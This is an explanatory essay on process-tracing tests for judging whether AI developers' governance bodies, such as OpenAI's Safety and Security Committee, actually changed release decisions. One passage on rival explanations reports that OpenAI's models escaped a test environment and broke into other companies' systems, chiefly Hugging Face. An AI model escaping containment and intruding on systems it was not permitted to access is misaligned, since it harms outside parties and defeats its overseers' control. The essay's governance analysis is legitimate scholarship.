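# Process-tracing tests for claims that an AI developer's governance body changed a decision

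## What does it mean for a governance body to change a decision?

Companies that build advanced AI have set up boards, committees and trusts with formal power to oversee or overrule their managers. OpenAI and Anthropic both present such governance bodies as a safeguard for decisions about powerful models, and members sometimes report having changed what a company did. On May 12, 2026, Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor who chairs the Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's nonprofit board, testified in federal court in Oakland, California, that the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models". Not For Private Gain (2026), an advocacy group critical of OpenAI's 2025 restructuring, quoted the testimony in a September report and pointed out that the public has no details of when or why the committee used this authority.

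Even if Kolter's statement is entirely accurate, the committee's requests may not have changed anything. A request changed a release date only if OpenAI's executives had intended to release the model earlier, still intended to when the committee asked, and moved the date because the committee asked. Kolter's statement would also be accurate if the executives had already decided to wait, perhaps after a bad safety test, and the committee then formally requested a delay that was going to happen anyway.

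An intervention is an act by a governance body without which a decision would have differed in content or timing. Ratification is a governance body's approval of what management had already decided. Management here means the chief executive and the executives and staff who report to that person. Outsiders have trouble telling intervention from ratification because both may leave the same evidence. For example, they may see a meeting, a vote and a later launch whether a committee overruled management's launch date or approved a postponement management had already chosen.

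### The bodies

OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit, and the nonprofit's board still heads the organization. In October 2025 OpenAI restructured its business as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors may weigh a stated public purpose against stockholders' financial interests. Only the nonprofit can appoint the corporation's directors, and it can also remove them. The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee oversees how OpenAI develops and releases models. Under OpenAI's agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, the committee can require the company to halt a release. An earlier internal body, the Deployment Safety Board, evaluated models before deployment. Anthropic's counterpart is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees who have no financial stake in the company and elect part of its board.

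These bodies differ in how independent they are of management, and that affects what counts as an intervention. If staff who reported to the chief executive sat on the Deployment Safety Board and held a model back, management was restraining itself, and nobody outside management overruled it. That may still be good practice. *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* reported testimony in Oakland by Rosie Campbell, a former employee, that OpenAI needed reliable safety processes "to set strong precedents" even for a model that posed no huge risk.

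OpenAI's full board is partly separate from the company it oversees. Sam Altman, the chief executive, is also a director, and in September 2026 every director of the nonprofit except Kolter also sat on the board of the corporation that the nonprofit oversees. The Safety and Security Committee is more separate, at least in that Kolter chairs it. But its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence of any staff dedicated to supporting its oversight. Such a committee will tend to get its information from the people it oversees.

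### Power, use and effect

Formal power is what a body's founding documents and contracts allow it to do. Use is the body exercising that power. Effect is the difference that use made to the decision. Each needs its own evidence, and it is easy to offer evidence of one as proof of another. A charter can prove power, and minutes or sworn testimony can prove use. Effect depends on a counterfactual, a statement of what would have happened had some condition been different, which cannot be looked up in a file.

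In November 2023 the board of OpenAI's nonprofit used its power to dismiss Altman, but he was back five days later. Altman later said on a podcast that the board had the legal ability to fire him but that "in practice it didn't quite work", and he called this a kind of governance failure. California Insider reported that the remark came up at the Oakland trial, where OpenAI's lawyer gave Altman a chance to clarify it. He said the outgoing board had technically fired him, rehired him and appointed a new board. Which of his two accounts is better depends on whether the decision in question is who ran OpenAI that December or who sat on its board.

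Kolter's testimony needs the same care. Not For Private Gain reviewed each of OpenAI's commitments to the attorneys general and rated the company compliant on the committee's right to require safeguards and halt releases, citing the testimony as its reason. The rating is fair because it concerns whether the committee holds that right and can exercise it. Concluding that models came out later than OpenAI's executives wanted would require more evidence.

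A governance body can also affect decisions without using its powers. Managers who expect a committee to object may drop a plan before the committee hears of it, which political scientists call an anticipated reaction. Much of the case for Anthropic's Trust rests on this kind of influence. When Anthropic introduced the Trust, it wrote that it did not expect trustees to intervene in day-to-day decisions or ordinary commercial strategy. It argued that directors who answer to the Trust as well as to stockholders would have incentives to balance profit against public benefit. Those incentives could work without any trustee objecting to anything. Such influence may be real, even large, but it meets the definition of an intervention only if the body did something that an observer could identify and date.

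### The parts of a claim

A claim that a governance body changed a decision has five parts: the body, the decision, the baseline plan (what management intended to do before the body acted), the act, and the change. Kolter's statement, as quoted in Not For Private Gain, includes some of these parts.

| Part | What a complete claim specifies | Kolter's statement |
|---|---|---|
| Body | Who acted, and how separate they were from management | The Safety and Security Committee |
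| Decision | Which choice, about which model | Release of "models", without names |
| Baseline plan | What management intended just before the body acted | Not public |
| Act | What the body did, when and in what form | A formal request, on two occasions; dates and reasons not public |
| Change | How the outcome differed from the baseline plan | Apparently a later release; length of delay not public |

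The baseline plan is the hardest element to establish because it exists only in management's minds and internal documents, and it changes. A company may plan in December to launch in March, postpone the launch in February to April because the model is not ready, and then hear from its safety committee in March. The committee seems to have delayed the launch by a month if the baseline is the December plan, but it may have delayed nothing if the baseline is what management intended the day before the committee spoke.

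Whether a governance body changed a decision also depends on how finely the claim describes that decision. Whether to release a model is a different decision from whether to release it on Tuesday, to everyone, with the present safeguards, and a committee can change the second without changing the first. Directors who say they delayed a launch by a week may be right, but if the company then tells the public that its board decides which models are safe to release, it is making a much larger claim on the same evidence.

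The change can take several forms. A veto stops a plan outright. A delay moves its date, and a body can cause one by requesting it or, as Kolter said had also happened, by asking for more data before its final review. An added condition lets the plan go ahead with a requirement such as closer monitoring or a smaller group of first users. A reversal undoes a decision management had made. Reversals are the easiest to trace if management had announced the original decision, because the announcement establishes the baseline plan. Delays are among the hardest to trace because launch dates slip for engineering, commercial and safety reasons, so a late launch alone is poor evidence of who moved it.

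Governance bodies can also change who makes later decisions, by replacing a manager or appointing a director. Piedmont Exedra reported that David Schizer, an expert witness at the Oakland trial, described selecting and evaluating the chief executive as a particularly important responsibility of a nonprofit's board, and said the board may properly discharge one who is not advancing the mission. A dismissal or an appointment is usually simple to verify. To show that it altered a later decision, such as a model release, one must also show that the new person decided something the old one would have decided differently. Claims about Anthropic's Trust will often need this further evidence, since electing directors is its main power.

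### Rival explanations

A rival explanation is another account of the same decision in which the governance body made less difference than the claim implies, or none. Four rival explanations are common enough to check every time.

Management may have decided on a delay before the committee requires one. OpenAI announced in *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) that its leadership would brief the committee on safety evaluations for major releases. Executives are therefore likely to know the results before the committee does, and they have time to change their plans before it meets. Kolter testified that the committee had met no pushback when it exercised its authority, but executives would not have pushed back whether they were deferring to the committee or wanted the delay themselves.

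Sometimes the same test result or incident leads both the governance body and management to act. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of at least one other company. The main victim was Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In August OpenAI announced new safeguards and steps to slow its training. If the committee had called for a slowdown that same week, the incident would have caused both the call and the slowdown, but the order of events could easily have made the committee look responsible. Not For Private Gain noted that it is unknown whether the committee played any part in the decisions that led up to the incident.

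An outside authority may have forced the change. The attorneys general of California and Delaware secured 20 concessions from OpenAI when they permitted its 2025 restructuring, and the committee's right to halt releases is among the terms. A director who credits the nonprofit's board with preserving that right has to show that the board would have preserved it without pressure from the two officials. Courts, investors and business partners can apply similar pressure.

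The body and another cause may also have acted together. Suppose a model fails a safety test, and executives delay the release only because the committee insists. The committee would not have insisted without the failed test, so it cannot take all the credit, but this is still an intervention. Now suppose the failed test alone would have led the executives to wait. The committee's demand would also have been enough to stop the launch, but it made no difference because the executives would have waited anyway. Philosophers call this overdetermination, and it is not an intervention under the definition above. Many real cases probably fall between these two. If executives planned to wait two weeks but waited six because the committee insisted, the committee accounts for only four weeks of the delay.

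A prior decision by management is probably the hardest of these to exclude, because a chief executive can decide in a private conversation, while incidents and regulators tend to leave public traces.

### Evidence from a single case

Nobody has a set of hundreds of comparable model launches, some under a safety committee and some without one, from which to estimate how much difference a committee makes on average. Process tracing, a method from political science, instead infers causes within one case from evidence about the steps that led to the outcome. The researcher asks how probable each piece of evidence would be if the claim were true and how probable under a rival explanation. The researcher then sorts the evidence with four tests that differ in how much a pass or a failure proves.

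Most evidence about those steps is in private emails and board minutes. The main public source of sworn evidence is *Musk v. Altman*, the case in which Kolter testified. Elon Musk co-founded OpenAI and invested $38 million in its first years. He accused Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, of shifting it toward making money without his knowledge. Claims of breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment against OpenAI and its leaders went to trial, and Microsoft faced a further claim of aiding and abetting. Musk wanted about $150 billion in damages. He also asked the court to remove Altman from OpenAI's board and undo the company's for-profit status, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*.

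On May 18, 2026, the nine jurors found that Musk had sued too late. The jury was only advisory, as OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) explained, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its verdict the same day and dismissed the claims. Musk said he would appeal. The jurors never got past the first question on the verdict form, according to the Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). The verdict therefore does not settle whether OpenAI kept to its mission or whether its board was in control.

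The trial is valuable for its sworn testimony, which came from both the governance side (Kolter, the board's chair Bret Taylor and the former directors Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley) and the management side (Altman, Brockman and the former chief technology officer Mira Murati). This testimony carries more weight than a press release because a witness who lies under oath risks prosecution. It is not neutral, however. KTVU's *Live updates* recorded that Kolter was a defense witness. Musk accused OpenAI's leaders of putting profit before safety, so a committee that had held models back was helpful to the defense. The legal claims also concerned a charity's purpose and its money, and did not depend on what launch date the executives had in mind before the committee spoke.

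The judge had also limited the evidence before the trial began. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Pretrial Order No. 2* (2026) let OpenAI's witnesses say that the restructuring had involved negotiations with the two attorneys general. They could not describe the specifics or the officials' final decisions, because neither side had called anyone from those offices who could be cross-examined. The judge also barred defense witnesses from testifying that a prominent law firm, WilmerHale, had independently investigated Altman's 2023 dismissal. These limits are reasonable for a jury trial, but they leave little evidence in the record about pressure from the attorneys general, which is the rival explanation that most needs checking when trying to work out who changed OpenAI's plans in 2025.

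## How do the four process-tracing tests work?

The political scientist Stephen Van Evera described the four tests in a 1997 guide to research methods, and Andrew Bennett reworked them in 2010. Collier's *Understanding Process Tracing* (2011) adapted Bennett's version for teaching. Mahoney's *The Logic of Process Tracing Tests in the Social Sciences* (2012) examined what makes a test strong or weak.

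The tests depend on two properties of evidence. Certainty is how confidently a researcher would expect to find the evidence if the claim were true. Uniqueness is whether the researcher would expect it only under that claim and not under rival explanations. Each property can be high or low, which gives four combinations.

| | Low uniqueness: rivals also predict the evidence | High uniqueness: rivals do not predict it |
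|---|---|---|
| High certainty | Hoop test | Doubly decisive test |
| Low certainty | Straw-in-the-wind test | Smoking-gun test |

A claim must pass a hoop test to stay in contention, but other claims may pass the same test. Passing a smoking-gun test strongly supports a claim, but failing one doesn't rule it out, just as a suspect found without a smoking gun may still be guilty. Collier stated the tests in strict terms: failing a hoop test eliminates a claim, and passing a smoking-gun test confirms it. But Collier also warned researchers not to take the categories rigidly, and most real evidence falls between these extremes.

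### One committee, four tests

Suppose an AI company plans to release a model on March 3. Its safety committee meets on February 26, and the company releases the model on March 24. The committee's chair later says that the committee caused the three-week delay. The rival explanation is that management had already decided to delay the release before the committee met.

One hoop test is whether the committee discussed the model before the company changed the date. If the chair is right, it almost certainly did. Minutes showing that the committee first discussed the model on March 10 would be strong evidence against the claim, although a member might have phoned the chief executive in February. A discussion on February 26 would support the claim only a little, because a committee that meets every month will often have discussed a model before its release date moves, whether or not the committee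 influenced the change.

A smoking gun could be an email in which the chief executive told a deputy, on the evening of February 26, that the model was ready and the committee had blocked the launch. A chief executive who had already decided to wait would have little reason to write that. Even if the chair is right, a researcher may not find such an email, because executives also talk in person and companies rarely publish their correspondence.

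For a doubly decisive test, suppose the company keeps an internal launch schedule with a history of every edit. Staff use it to book servers and publicity, so managers who change a date update the schedule within hours. When the committee met, the schedule should still have listed March 3 if the committee caused the delay, but a later date if management had already decided to wait.

The company's public announcement on March 24 is a straw in the wind. It mentions extra time for safety work. A company is slightly more likely to say this if the committee demanded the delay, but it might say the same about almost any late launch.

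### Working out the odds

Bayes' rule, a basic theorem of probability, gives the amount by which each piece of evidence should change a reader's confidence. In its odds form, the rule is:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the rival explanation is true. The odds on a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. A reader who first gives the chair's claim a 20% chance and the rival the remaining 80% has odds of 0.20 / 0.80, or 0.25, on the chair's claim.

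For the hoop test, suppose the probability of a recorded discussion before the date changed is 0.95 if the committee caused the delay and 0.60 if management had already decided. Finding the discussion multiplies the odds that the committee caused the delay by 0.95 / 0.60, about 1.58, which raises them from 0.25 to 0.396. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds gives a probability of 28%. If complete minutes contain no such discussion, the multiplier is the ratio of the probabilities of not finding one, 0.05 / 0.40, or 0.125, and the claim's probability falls to 3%.

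The same steps give the results for the other tests, each starting from 20%:

| Test | Probability of evidence if the committee caused the delay | Probability if management had already decided | Claim after a pass | Claim after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoop | 0.95 | 0.60 | 28% (ratio 1.58) | 3% (ratio 0.125) |
| Smoking gun | 0.20 | 0.02 | 71% (ratio 10) | 17% (ratio 0.82) |
| Doubly decisive | 0.95 | 0.05 | 83% (ratio 19) | 1% (ratio 0.053) |
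| Straw in the wind | 0.60 | 0.50 | 23% (ratio 1.2) | 17% (ratio 0.80) |

These percentages are illustrative. Nobody has measured how often chief executives complain by email about their safety committees, and another reader could reasonably choose different numbers, so the pattern matters more than the exact values. Passing a test can raise the odds of the claim a lot only if the evidence is unique, meaning it was improbable under the rival explanation. The effect of failing depends on certainty, because the odds can fall a lot only if the evidence was probable under the claim.

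Even a doubly decisive test does not settle the matter by itself, because the result also depends on how plausible the claim was to begin with. The edit history of the launch schedule would have raised a reader's confidence in the claim from 50% to 95%, but only to 50% if the reader had started at 5%.

### How strong is a particular test?

The smallest probabilities need the most care. The email is strong evidence because the table puts its chance of existing at only 0.02 if management had already decided to wait. But a chief executive might blame the committee for an unpopular delay to avoid an argument with staff or investors. If that possibility increases the chance to 0.10, the likelihood ratio drops from 10 to 2, and the email raises the claim's probability to 33% instead of 71%.

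Mahoney explained that this kind of weakness arises because every test relies on a generalization about how the world usually works. The email test relies on executives not blaming committees for delays they chose themselves, and the schedule test relies on managers updating the schedule promptly. If the generalization is doubtful, a hoop or smoking-gun test becomes a straw-in-the-wind test, and if it is wrong, the conclusion may be badly wrong too.

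Collier made a similar point with the Sherlock Holmes story "Silver Blaze," in which the racehorse trainer John Straker has died from a savage blow to the head. One suspect, Fitzroy Simpson, is timid. If a detective assumes that a timid man would never strike such a blow, timidity is a hoop test and rules Simpson out. If the detective assumes only that timid men seldom do such things, it is a straw-in-the-wind test and Simpson remains a suspect. Likewise, people who disagree about a governance body may agree on every document but differ over what executives normally do.

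Mahoney also corrected the usual summary of the tests, which holds that passing a hoop test does little to support a claim and failing a smoking-gun test does little to weaken it. How much either result matters depends on how common the evidence is in general. One of Mahoney's examples comes from work by Jean Drèze and Amartya Sen on the Indian state of Kerala. They argued that women there had relatively high status, which meant that female literacy and survival should also have been relatively high. Both were, and because this was unusual in India, the argument passed a hard hoop test and gained real support. Drèze and Sen also considered whether people in Kerala ate too few calories. Widespread severe undernutrition would have been smoking-gun evidence that they did. It was common elsewhere in India but comparatively rare in Kerala, so its absence counted heavily against the idea.

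The committee example illustrates both adjustments. The hoop test was easy to pass because the committee met every month. If it had met only once that year, a discussion just before the date changed would have been less likely to happen by chance. If the probability of that discussion under the rival explanation fell from 0.60 to 0.20, a pass would raise the claim's probability to 54%. For the smoking-gun test, a court order to hand over all the executives' emails would make an email blaming the committee much more likely to surface if the chair was right, with a probability of perhaps 0.70, against 0.05 under the rival explanation. Failing to find one would then cut the claim's probability to about 7%, compared with 17% in the original smoking-gun test.

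### Combining evidence

A single doubly decisive test is rare in social science, as Bennett has noted, but several weaker tests may together be just as conclusive. In Collier's account of how Holmes explains Straker's death in "Silver Blaze," hoop tests rule out both Simpson and suicide. Several straws in the wind then point to the remaining suspect, the horse, which had kicked Straker. Elimination works only if the list of suspects is complete. Ruling out a failed safety test and a call from a regulator does not show that a committee delayed the model, because a shortage of servers could have caused the delay.

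Weak evidence can also add up. A reader can multiply the likelihood ratios of separate items, so 13 straws in the wind, each with the ratio of 1.2 used above, would raise the odds slightly more than the chief executive's email did. This works only if the items are independent, meaning that finding one does not change the probability of finding another, whether the reader assumes the claim or its rival is true. Evidence about company boards seldom meets this condition.

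Suppose a newspaper reports that the committee blocked the launch. The probability of such a report is 0.40 if the claim is true and 0.10 if the rival is true. The ratio is 4, which raises the claim's probability from 20% to 50%. A second newspaper then publishes the same story. If both reporters relied on the same committee member, the second story was likely to appear once that person had started talking, whether or not the account was true. Its ratio is then close to 1, so the claim's probability should stay near 50%. Multiplying by 4 again would wrongly raise it to 80%.

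The correct ratio for the second report is its probability given the claim and the first report, divided by its probability given the rival and the first report. If the second reporter had also spoken to somebody in management, these probabilities might be 0.60 and 0.30, which would give a ratio of 2 and raise the claim's probability to 67%. News stories about Zico Kolter's testimony in Oakland all rest on one witness, so ten of them are hardly better evidence of what happened at OpenAI than the transcript is.

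Shared sources are sometimes less obvious. Two directors may have compared recollections before their interviews, or refreshed their memories from the same press release. Dependence can also make evidence stronger than simple multiplication would suggest. A manager's message on February 26 confirming that the launch schedule was up to date would not, by itself, be evidence about the committee. But if the schedule still listed March 3, the message would remove the main reason for doubting the schedule.

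### Explanations that can both be true

The calculations so far have assumed that either the committee caused the delay or management had already decided on it, so any evidence that supported one explanation weakened the other. The same is true in Collier's original table of the tests, where passing a doubly decisive test confirms one hypothesis and eliminates all the others.

Rohlfing (2014) objected that this standard reading confuses uniqueness with contradiction. Evidence can be unique to a hypothesis, in that no other hypothesis predicts it, without contradicting the others. Rohlfing's main example was Daniel Ziblatt's study of electoral fraud in nineteenth-century Germany. Landowners might have rigged elections by taking over the local administration or by threatening the people who depended on them. Each method would leave its own traces. Finding a landowner in charge of the local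 administration supports the first account, but the same landowner could also have threatened tenants.

By contrast, the theories conflict in another of Rohlfing's examples, a study of trade negotiations in the 1970s. One theory held that governments would cooperate whenever they gained, even if other countries gained more. The other held that governments cared whether they gained more than other countries. Evidence for one theory is therefore evidence against the other. Rohlfing proposed mutual exclusiveness as a third dimension of the tests, alongside certainty and uniqueness. Where hypotheses are not mutually exclusive, researchers should look for separate evidence for and against each one.

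Rohlfing also suggested choosing cases in which only one of the explanations could have operated. This is good advice for someone studying elections across many districts, but it is less useful for checking a director's claim about one particular model, because the director has already chosen the case.

In the committee example, the launch schedule contradicts the explanation that management had already decided to wait, because the two accounts imply different launch dates in the schedule as of February 26. But it does not rule out that the model failed a safety test that afternoon, or that a regulator called the next day. The schedule is doubly decisive between two explanations but much weaker against a third, so anyone who claims to have found decisive evidence should specify which rival explanation it rules out.

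Sherry Zaks, a political scientist at the University of Southern California, developed a fuller account of how rivals can be related. Zaks (2017), in *Relationships Among Rivals (RAR)*, argued that mutually exclusive explanations are exceedingly rare in social science, although existing guidance covered only those. Collier's *Teaching Process Tracing* (2011), a set of exercises that drew on an early version of the framework, defined three relationships:

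- Mutually exclusive explanations cannot both be accepted. Either management had firmly settled on March 24 before the committee met, or it had not.
- Coincident explanations work independently of each other. The committee's demand might have added two weeks to the delay while a shortage of servers added another.
- Congruent explanations interact to produce the outcome. A failed safety test might have led the committee to object, and also made executives willing to listen.

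The 2017 paper also included inclusive explanations, another kind of rival that can be true alongside the original claim. Confirming one explanation therefore does not refute a coincident, congruent or inclusive one. Zaks reanalyzed a well-known study of the 1898 Fashoda crisis, a standoff between Britain and France, and showed that the same evidence could support new and sometimes contradictory conclusions when the relationship between the explanations changed.

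Several causes can operate together, which seems to be a problem for Bayes' rule because it needs hypotheses that exclude each other. Bennett, Charman and Fairfield (2021) replied in *Understanding Bayesianism* that complete hypotheses about those causes still exclude each other. For example, only one of "only the committee caused the delay," "only management caused it" and "both contributed" can be true.

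Suppose a reader starts with a 10% probability that the committee alone caused the delay, 80% that management alone did, and 10% that management wanted a short delay and the committee made it longer. The probability of the chief executive's email is 0.20 under the first hypothesis, 0.02 under the second and 0.18 under the third. Multiplying each starting probability by the matching probability of the email, then scaling the results to total 100%, gives 37% for the committee alone, 30% for management alone and 33% for both. The probability that the committee made some difference has risen from 20% to 70%, but the email hardly helps to distinguish whether it caused all of the delay or only part of it. It takes much less evidence to support a claim that the committee intervened than a claim that it caused the entire three weeks.

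### Should researchers use explicit probabilities?

Scholars disagree about whether process tracers should write down numbers like these. Macartan Humphreys and Alan Jacobs made an early case for doing so in 2015. Collier later credited them with turning the two dimensions behind the tests into continuous scales, which let a researcher place a piece of evidence anywhere between a hoop test and a smoking gun.

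Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing*, proposed replacing the four tests with explicit Bayesian analysis. They applied it to a study Fairfield had published in 2013 on taxing economic elites in unequal democracies, which had originally used the tests. They treat a probability as a rational degree of belief given limited information, so it makes sense to assign one to an event that happened only once, such as a particular model release. The approach later became a book, *Social Inquiry and Bayesian Inference*. Bennett (2022), in *A Seminal Achievement*, welcomed the book as the first comprehensive approach to formal Bayesian process tracing. Bennett knows the method well but is not neutral, having already defended it in writing with Fairfield and Charman.

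Zaks (2020), in *Updating Bayesian(s)*, questioned supporters' claims that Bayesian process tracing lets researchers engage fully with rival explanations, that the order in which they consider evidence does not matter, and that the method guards against confirmation bias. Zaks concluded that the method as it stood introduced more bias than it corrected in many respects, and that researchers had better uses for the time it took to learn. In their 2021 reply, Bennett and colleagues were much more positive about the method and attributed some of the criticism to misunderstandings. They pointed out in their supplement that Bayes' rule holds universally because it is just a rearrangement of the product rule of probability. That is correct, but much of Zaks's criticism concerned what happens when people try to apply the rule.

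Zaks (2022), in *Return to the Scene of the Crime*, applied Bayesian reasoning to an invented murder in Los Angeles. A witness had seen a car belonging to one suspect, Adam, near the scene. Credit card receipts placed the other suspect, Bertrand, at a restaurant elsewhere half an hour before the body was found. Bertrand had also left a voicemail asking the victim to bring some paperwork to an office near the scene. Zaks gave equal starting probabilities to three hypotheses: Adam acted alone, Bertrand acted alone, or Bertrand lured the victim to Adam. Zaks then estimated how likely each clue was under each hypothesis and calculated a 92% probability for the third, that the two men had colluded, although no evidence connected them to each other or to the killing itself.

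The example is a fair warning, though the fault lies mostly in the inputs. Zaks judged the voicemail 12 times as likely under the plot as under Adam acting alone, and the other two clues did not distinguish between those hypotheses. The equal starting probabilities matter just as much, because an elaborate plot between two people with no known connection should probably start with a much lower probability than a lone killer. If the plot had started at one-twelfth of the probability that Adam acted alone, the two hypotheses would have ended up equally probable. A supporter of the method can say that writing down the numbers made this mistake easy to find, though a critic can answer that many readers would have remembered only the 92% figure.

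Some of Zaks's practical questions are harder to answer, such as how a researcher can know that the list of hypotheses is complete, and what to do when the probability of a clue depends on something unknown. The receipts, for instance, might be false evidence if Bertrand had lent someone a credit card to create an alibi. The committee example has the same problem, because what the email means depends on whether the chief executive was shifting blame.

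One way to handle the chief executive's unknown motive is to average over the possibilities. Suppose that, if management had already decided to wait, there is a 10% chance that the chief executive would want to blame the committee, and a 20% chance that an executive who wanted to would do so in an email that later surfaced. Multiplying these gives the 0.02 in the table. Raising the first chance to 50% gives 0.10, the figure that lowered the claim's probability from 71% to 33%. Averaging doesn't remove the uncertainty, but it shows that the conclusion depends on how often executives shift blame, and people can look for evidence on that.

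For claims about AI companies' boards, a published figure such as 71% would suggest more precision than the evidence can support. It is still worth calculating the probability with several sets of inputs. If all the reasonable sets lead to the same conclusion, a phrase such as "probably" or "very unlikely" is enough to convey it. If changing one disputed number changes the conclusion, readers should know which number.

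### Evidence that one event caused another

Process tracing faces a philosophical problem, with or without numbers. Whether a committee's objection changed a date depends on what would have happened without it, and documents cover only what did happen. In 2015 the philosopher Rosa Runhardt argued that researchers need comparisons with similar cases in which the supposed cause was absent. Wang (2026), in *Process Tracing and the Problem of Evaluating Causal Relationships Within a Case*, replied that sufficiently similar cases are hard to find and offered a partial solution based on detailed features of the outcome, such as when an event happened, how long it lasted and how quickly it developed. Different causes tend to produce outcomes with different features, so these features are evidence about the cause.

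Wang cited Bennett's work on why the Soviet Union did not use force to keep its allies in line in 1989. One explanation centered on the changing balance of power, another on a change in the Soviet ruling coalition, and a third on the lessons Soviet leaders had drawn from their failed war in Afghanistan. Bennett argued that the timing of the policy change fit the third explanation best, because it came when those leaders would have absorbed the lessons.

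The same reasoning could strengthen or weaken the invented chair's claim. Suppose the committee asked for three weeks to repeat a cybersecurity test. If that request caused the delay, the company should have repeated the test, the delay should have lasted about three weeks, and the launch should have followed soon after a satisfactory result. If a shortage of servers caused the delay, the launch should have followed the delivery of the servers, whatever happened with the test. A delay of nine weeks, or one in which nobody repeated the test, would weaken the chair's claim.

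Wang noted that such predictions hold only under suitable background assumptions, and the assumption about management is often the difficult one. If managers had already planned to spend three weeks repeating the same test, the delay would have looked the same without the committee.

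## What would management have done without the body?

Calling a committee's act an intervention implies a claim about what the company would have decided if the committee had not acted. Political scientists faced the same problem when they tried to define power. In *The Concept of Power*, Dahl (1957) proposed that A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. Dahl imagined standing on a street corner and commanding passing drivers to keep to the right. They all do, but Dahl has no power over them because they would have kept right anyway. A police officer who makes the same drivers turn off their usual route does have power over them. Likewise, a committee exercises no power over executives when it formally requests a delay they have already settled on.

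Dahl measured the amount of power as a difference between two probabilities:

M = p₁ − p₂

Here p₁ is the probability that B responds if A acts, and p₂ is the probability that B does the same if A does not. Suppose a student has a 1% chance of reading a book over the holidays, and a 99% chance if the professor threatens to fail students who don't. The professor's power over the student's holiday reading is 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98.

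Now suppose a company would postpone 90% of its launches if its safety committee asked, and 30% of the same launches if it did not, so M is 0.6. If the committee asked to delay 100 launches, 90 would be late. Assuming a request never prevents a delay, 30 of those 90 would have been late anyway, and the request caused the other 60 delays. Even with a committee this powerful, an outsider who knows only that a launch was late after a request should assign a one-in-three chance that the request changed nothing.

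The two percentages must refer to the same launches. A bad test can prompt both the committee and management to act, so comparing launches that had a committee request with launches that had none would attribute the effects of bad tests to the committee.

Dahl added that A's act must come before B's response, and that the two must be connected. In one of Dahl's examples, a company's president announces new policies and the top officials comply immediately, but the head of sales had suggested every one of those policies to the president. A committee chair who announces delays may be in the same position as that president if the chief executive suggested them.

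### Rules for imagining the alternative

Fearon (1991), in *Counterfactuals and Hypothesis Testing in Political Science*, argued that researchers who cannot run experiments have only two ways to test whether one event caused another. They can look for similar cases in which the supposed cause was absent, or imagine the same case without it. Anyone who says a committee delayed a model is already relying on the second method, which some historians reject as speculation. Fearon advised using it openly and specifying the alternative. "The committee delayed the model" could mean the company would otherwise have launched on the planned date, or only that it would have launched a few days sooner than it did.

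In 1996 Philip Tetlock and Aaron Belkin proposed six criteria for judging counterfactuals, and *Counterfactuals, Causal Inference, and Historical Analysis* (Levy 2015) revised and extended them. For company decisions, the most important advice from this literature is to change as little of the actual history as possible, keep to known facts, and trace the consequences only a short way.

The advice to change little is known as the minimal-rewrite rule. Supposing that the assassin of Archduke Franz Ferdinand missed in 1914 requires only a small change to history. A democratic Soviet Union in 1945 would have required so many other changes that nobody could work out what it would have meant for the Cold War. A committee's request is a good subject for a counterfactual because it is a single, specific decision, and it is a better one if the committee nearly decided differently. It is much easier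 to imagine the members approving a launch if they voted four to three for a delay than if they were unanimous. The historian Niall Ferguson would consider only alternatives that people at the time put in writing. Levy found this too strict because people do not write everything down and some records are lost.

*The logic of counterfactual analysis in case-study explanation* (Mahoney and Barrenechea 2019) showed that the rule tends to favor small events and chance happenings, and that the most important counterfactuals are often not the most plausible ones. It may be possible to work out what a company would have done in March if its committee had approved a launch in February. It is more important to know what OpenAI would be like today if a nonprofit had never controlled it, but no evidence is likely to settle that question.

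Even a small imagined change can bring others with it. Suppose a committee asked management to delay a launch because the company's chief scientist had privately warned its members that the model was unsafe. If the scientist had been satisfied, the committee would have approved the launch, but the executives might have felt reassured too, and launched on time. This case removes both the warning and the request, so it cannot isolate the effect of the request. The philosopher Nelson Goodman called the missing requirement cotenability: the facts used to predict the outcome must still hold after the imagined change. To meet it, the analyst should imagine that the scientist gave the same warning and the committee approved the launch anyway.

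Predictions about management should rest on what these managers are known to do. Predicting that they would have postponed the launch after a failed test relies on a rule, such as "this company does not launch models that fail security tests." Tetlock and Belkin asked that such rules hold in other cases, so the company's earlier launches are relevant evidence. If it released two previous models despite similar failures, the prediction is weak.

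Long chains of consequences are unreliable even if each step is likely. If each of five steps has an 80% chance of following from the one before, the whole chain has only a 33% chance of happening. It is reasonable to ask whether a model would have come out in March without the committee's request, but not whether the company would have lost its biggest customer a year later.

Each step also needs its own counterfactual evidence, as Runhardt argued in *Evidence for Causal Mechanisms in Social Science*. Suppose the committee sent its request on Monday, the chief executive told staff to postpone on Tuesday, and the launch schedule changed on Wednesday. To show that the request led to the instruction, a researcher needs evidence about whether the chief executive would have given it anyway, as well as proof that the events happened. To make such claims testable, Runhardt (2022) restated them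 as predictions about what would happen if someone changed the cause and set out evidence that could support each one in *Concrete Counterfactual Tests for Process Tracing*.

### No committee, or a committee that approved?

"Without the committee" can mean that the committee did not exist, or that it existed and approved the launch. Virmajoki (2020), in *Squeezing Water out of Stones*, explains why the choice matters with the example of eating oatmeal for breakfast. If the children had finished the oatmeal, Virmajoki would have eaten bread instead, but probably not if nobody had gone shopping, because then there would have been no bread either.

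Suppose an AI company plans to launch a model on March 1. On February 20 its safety committee asks the company to wait until April 1. On February 25 the model fails a cybersecurity test. The company launches on April 1, 31 days late.

If the committee had approved the launch on February 20, the model would still have failed the cybersecurity test five days later, and management might have delayed the launch until April 1 anyway to fix it. In that case, the committee's request would not have added to the delay. But the company built the test to have results to show the committee. If the committee had never existed, the company might not have built the test and would then have launched on March 1, so the committee's existence would account for the full 31-day delay.

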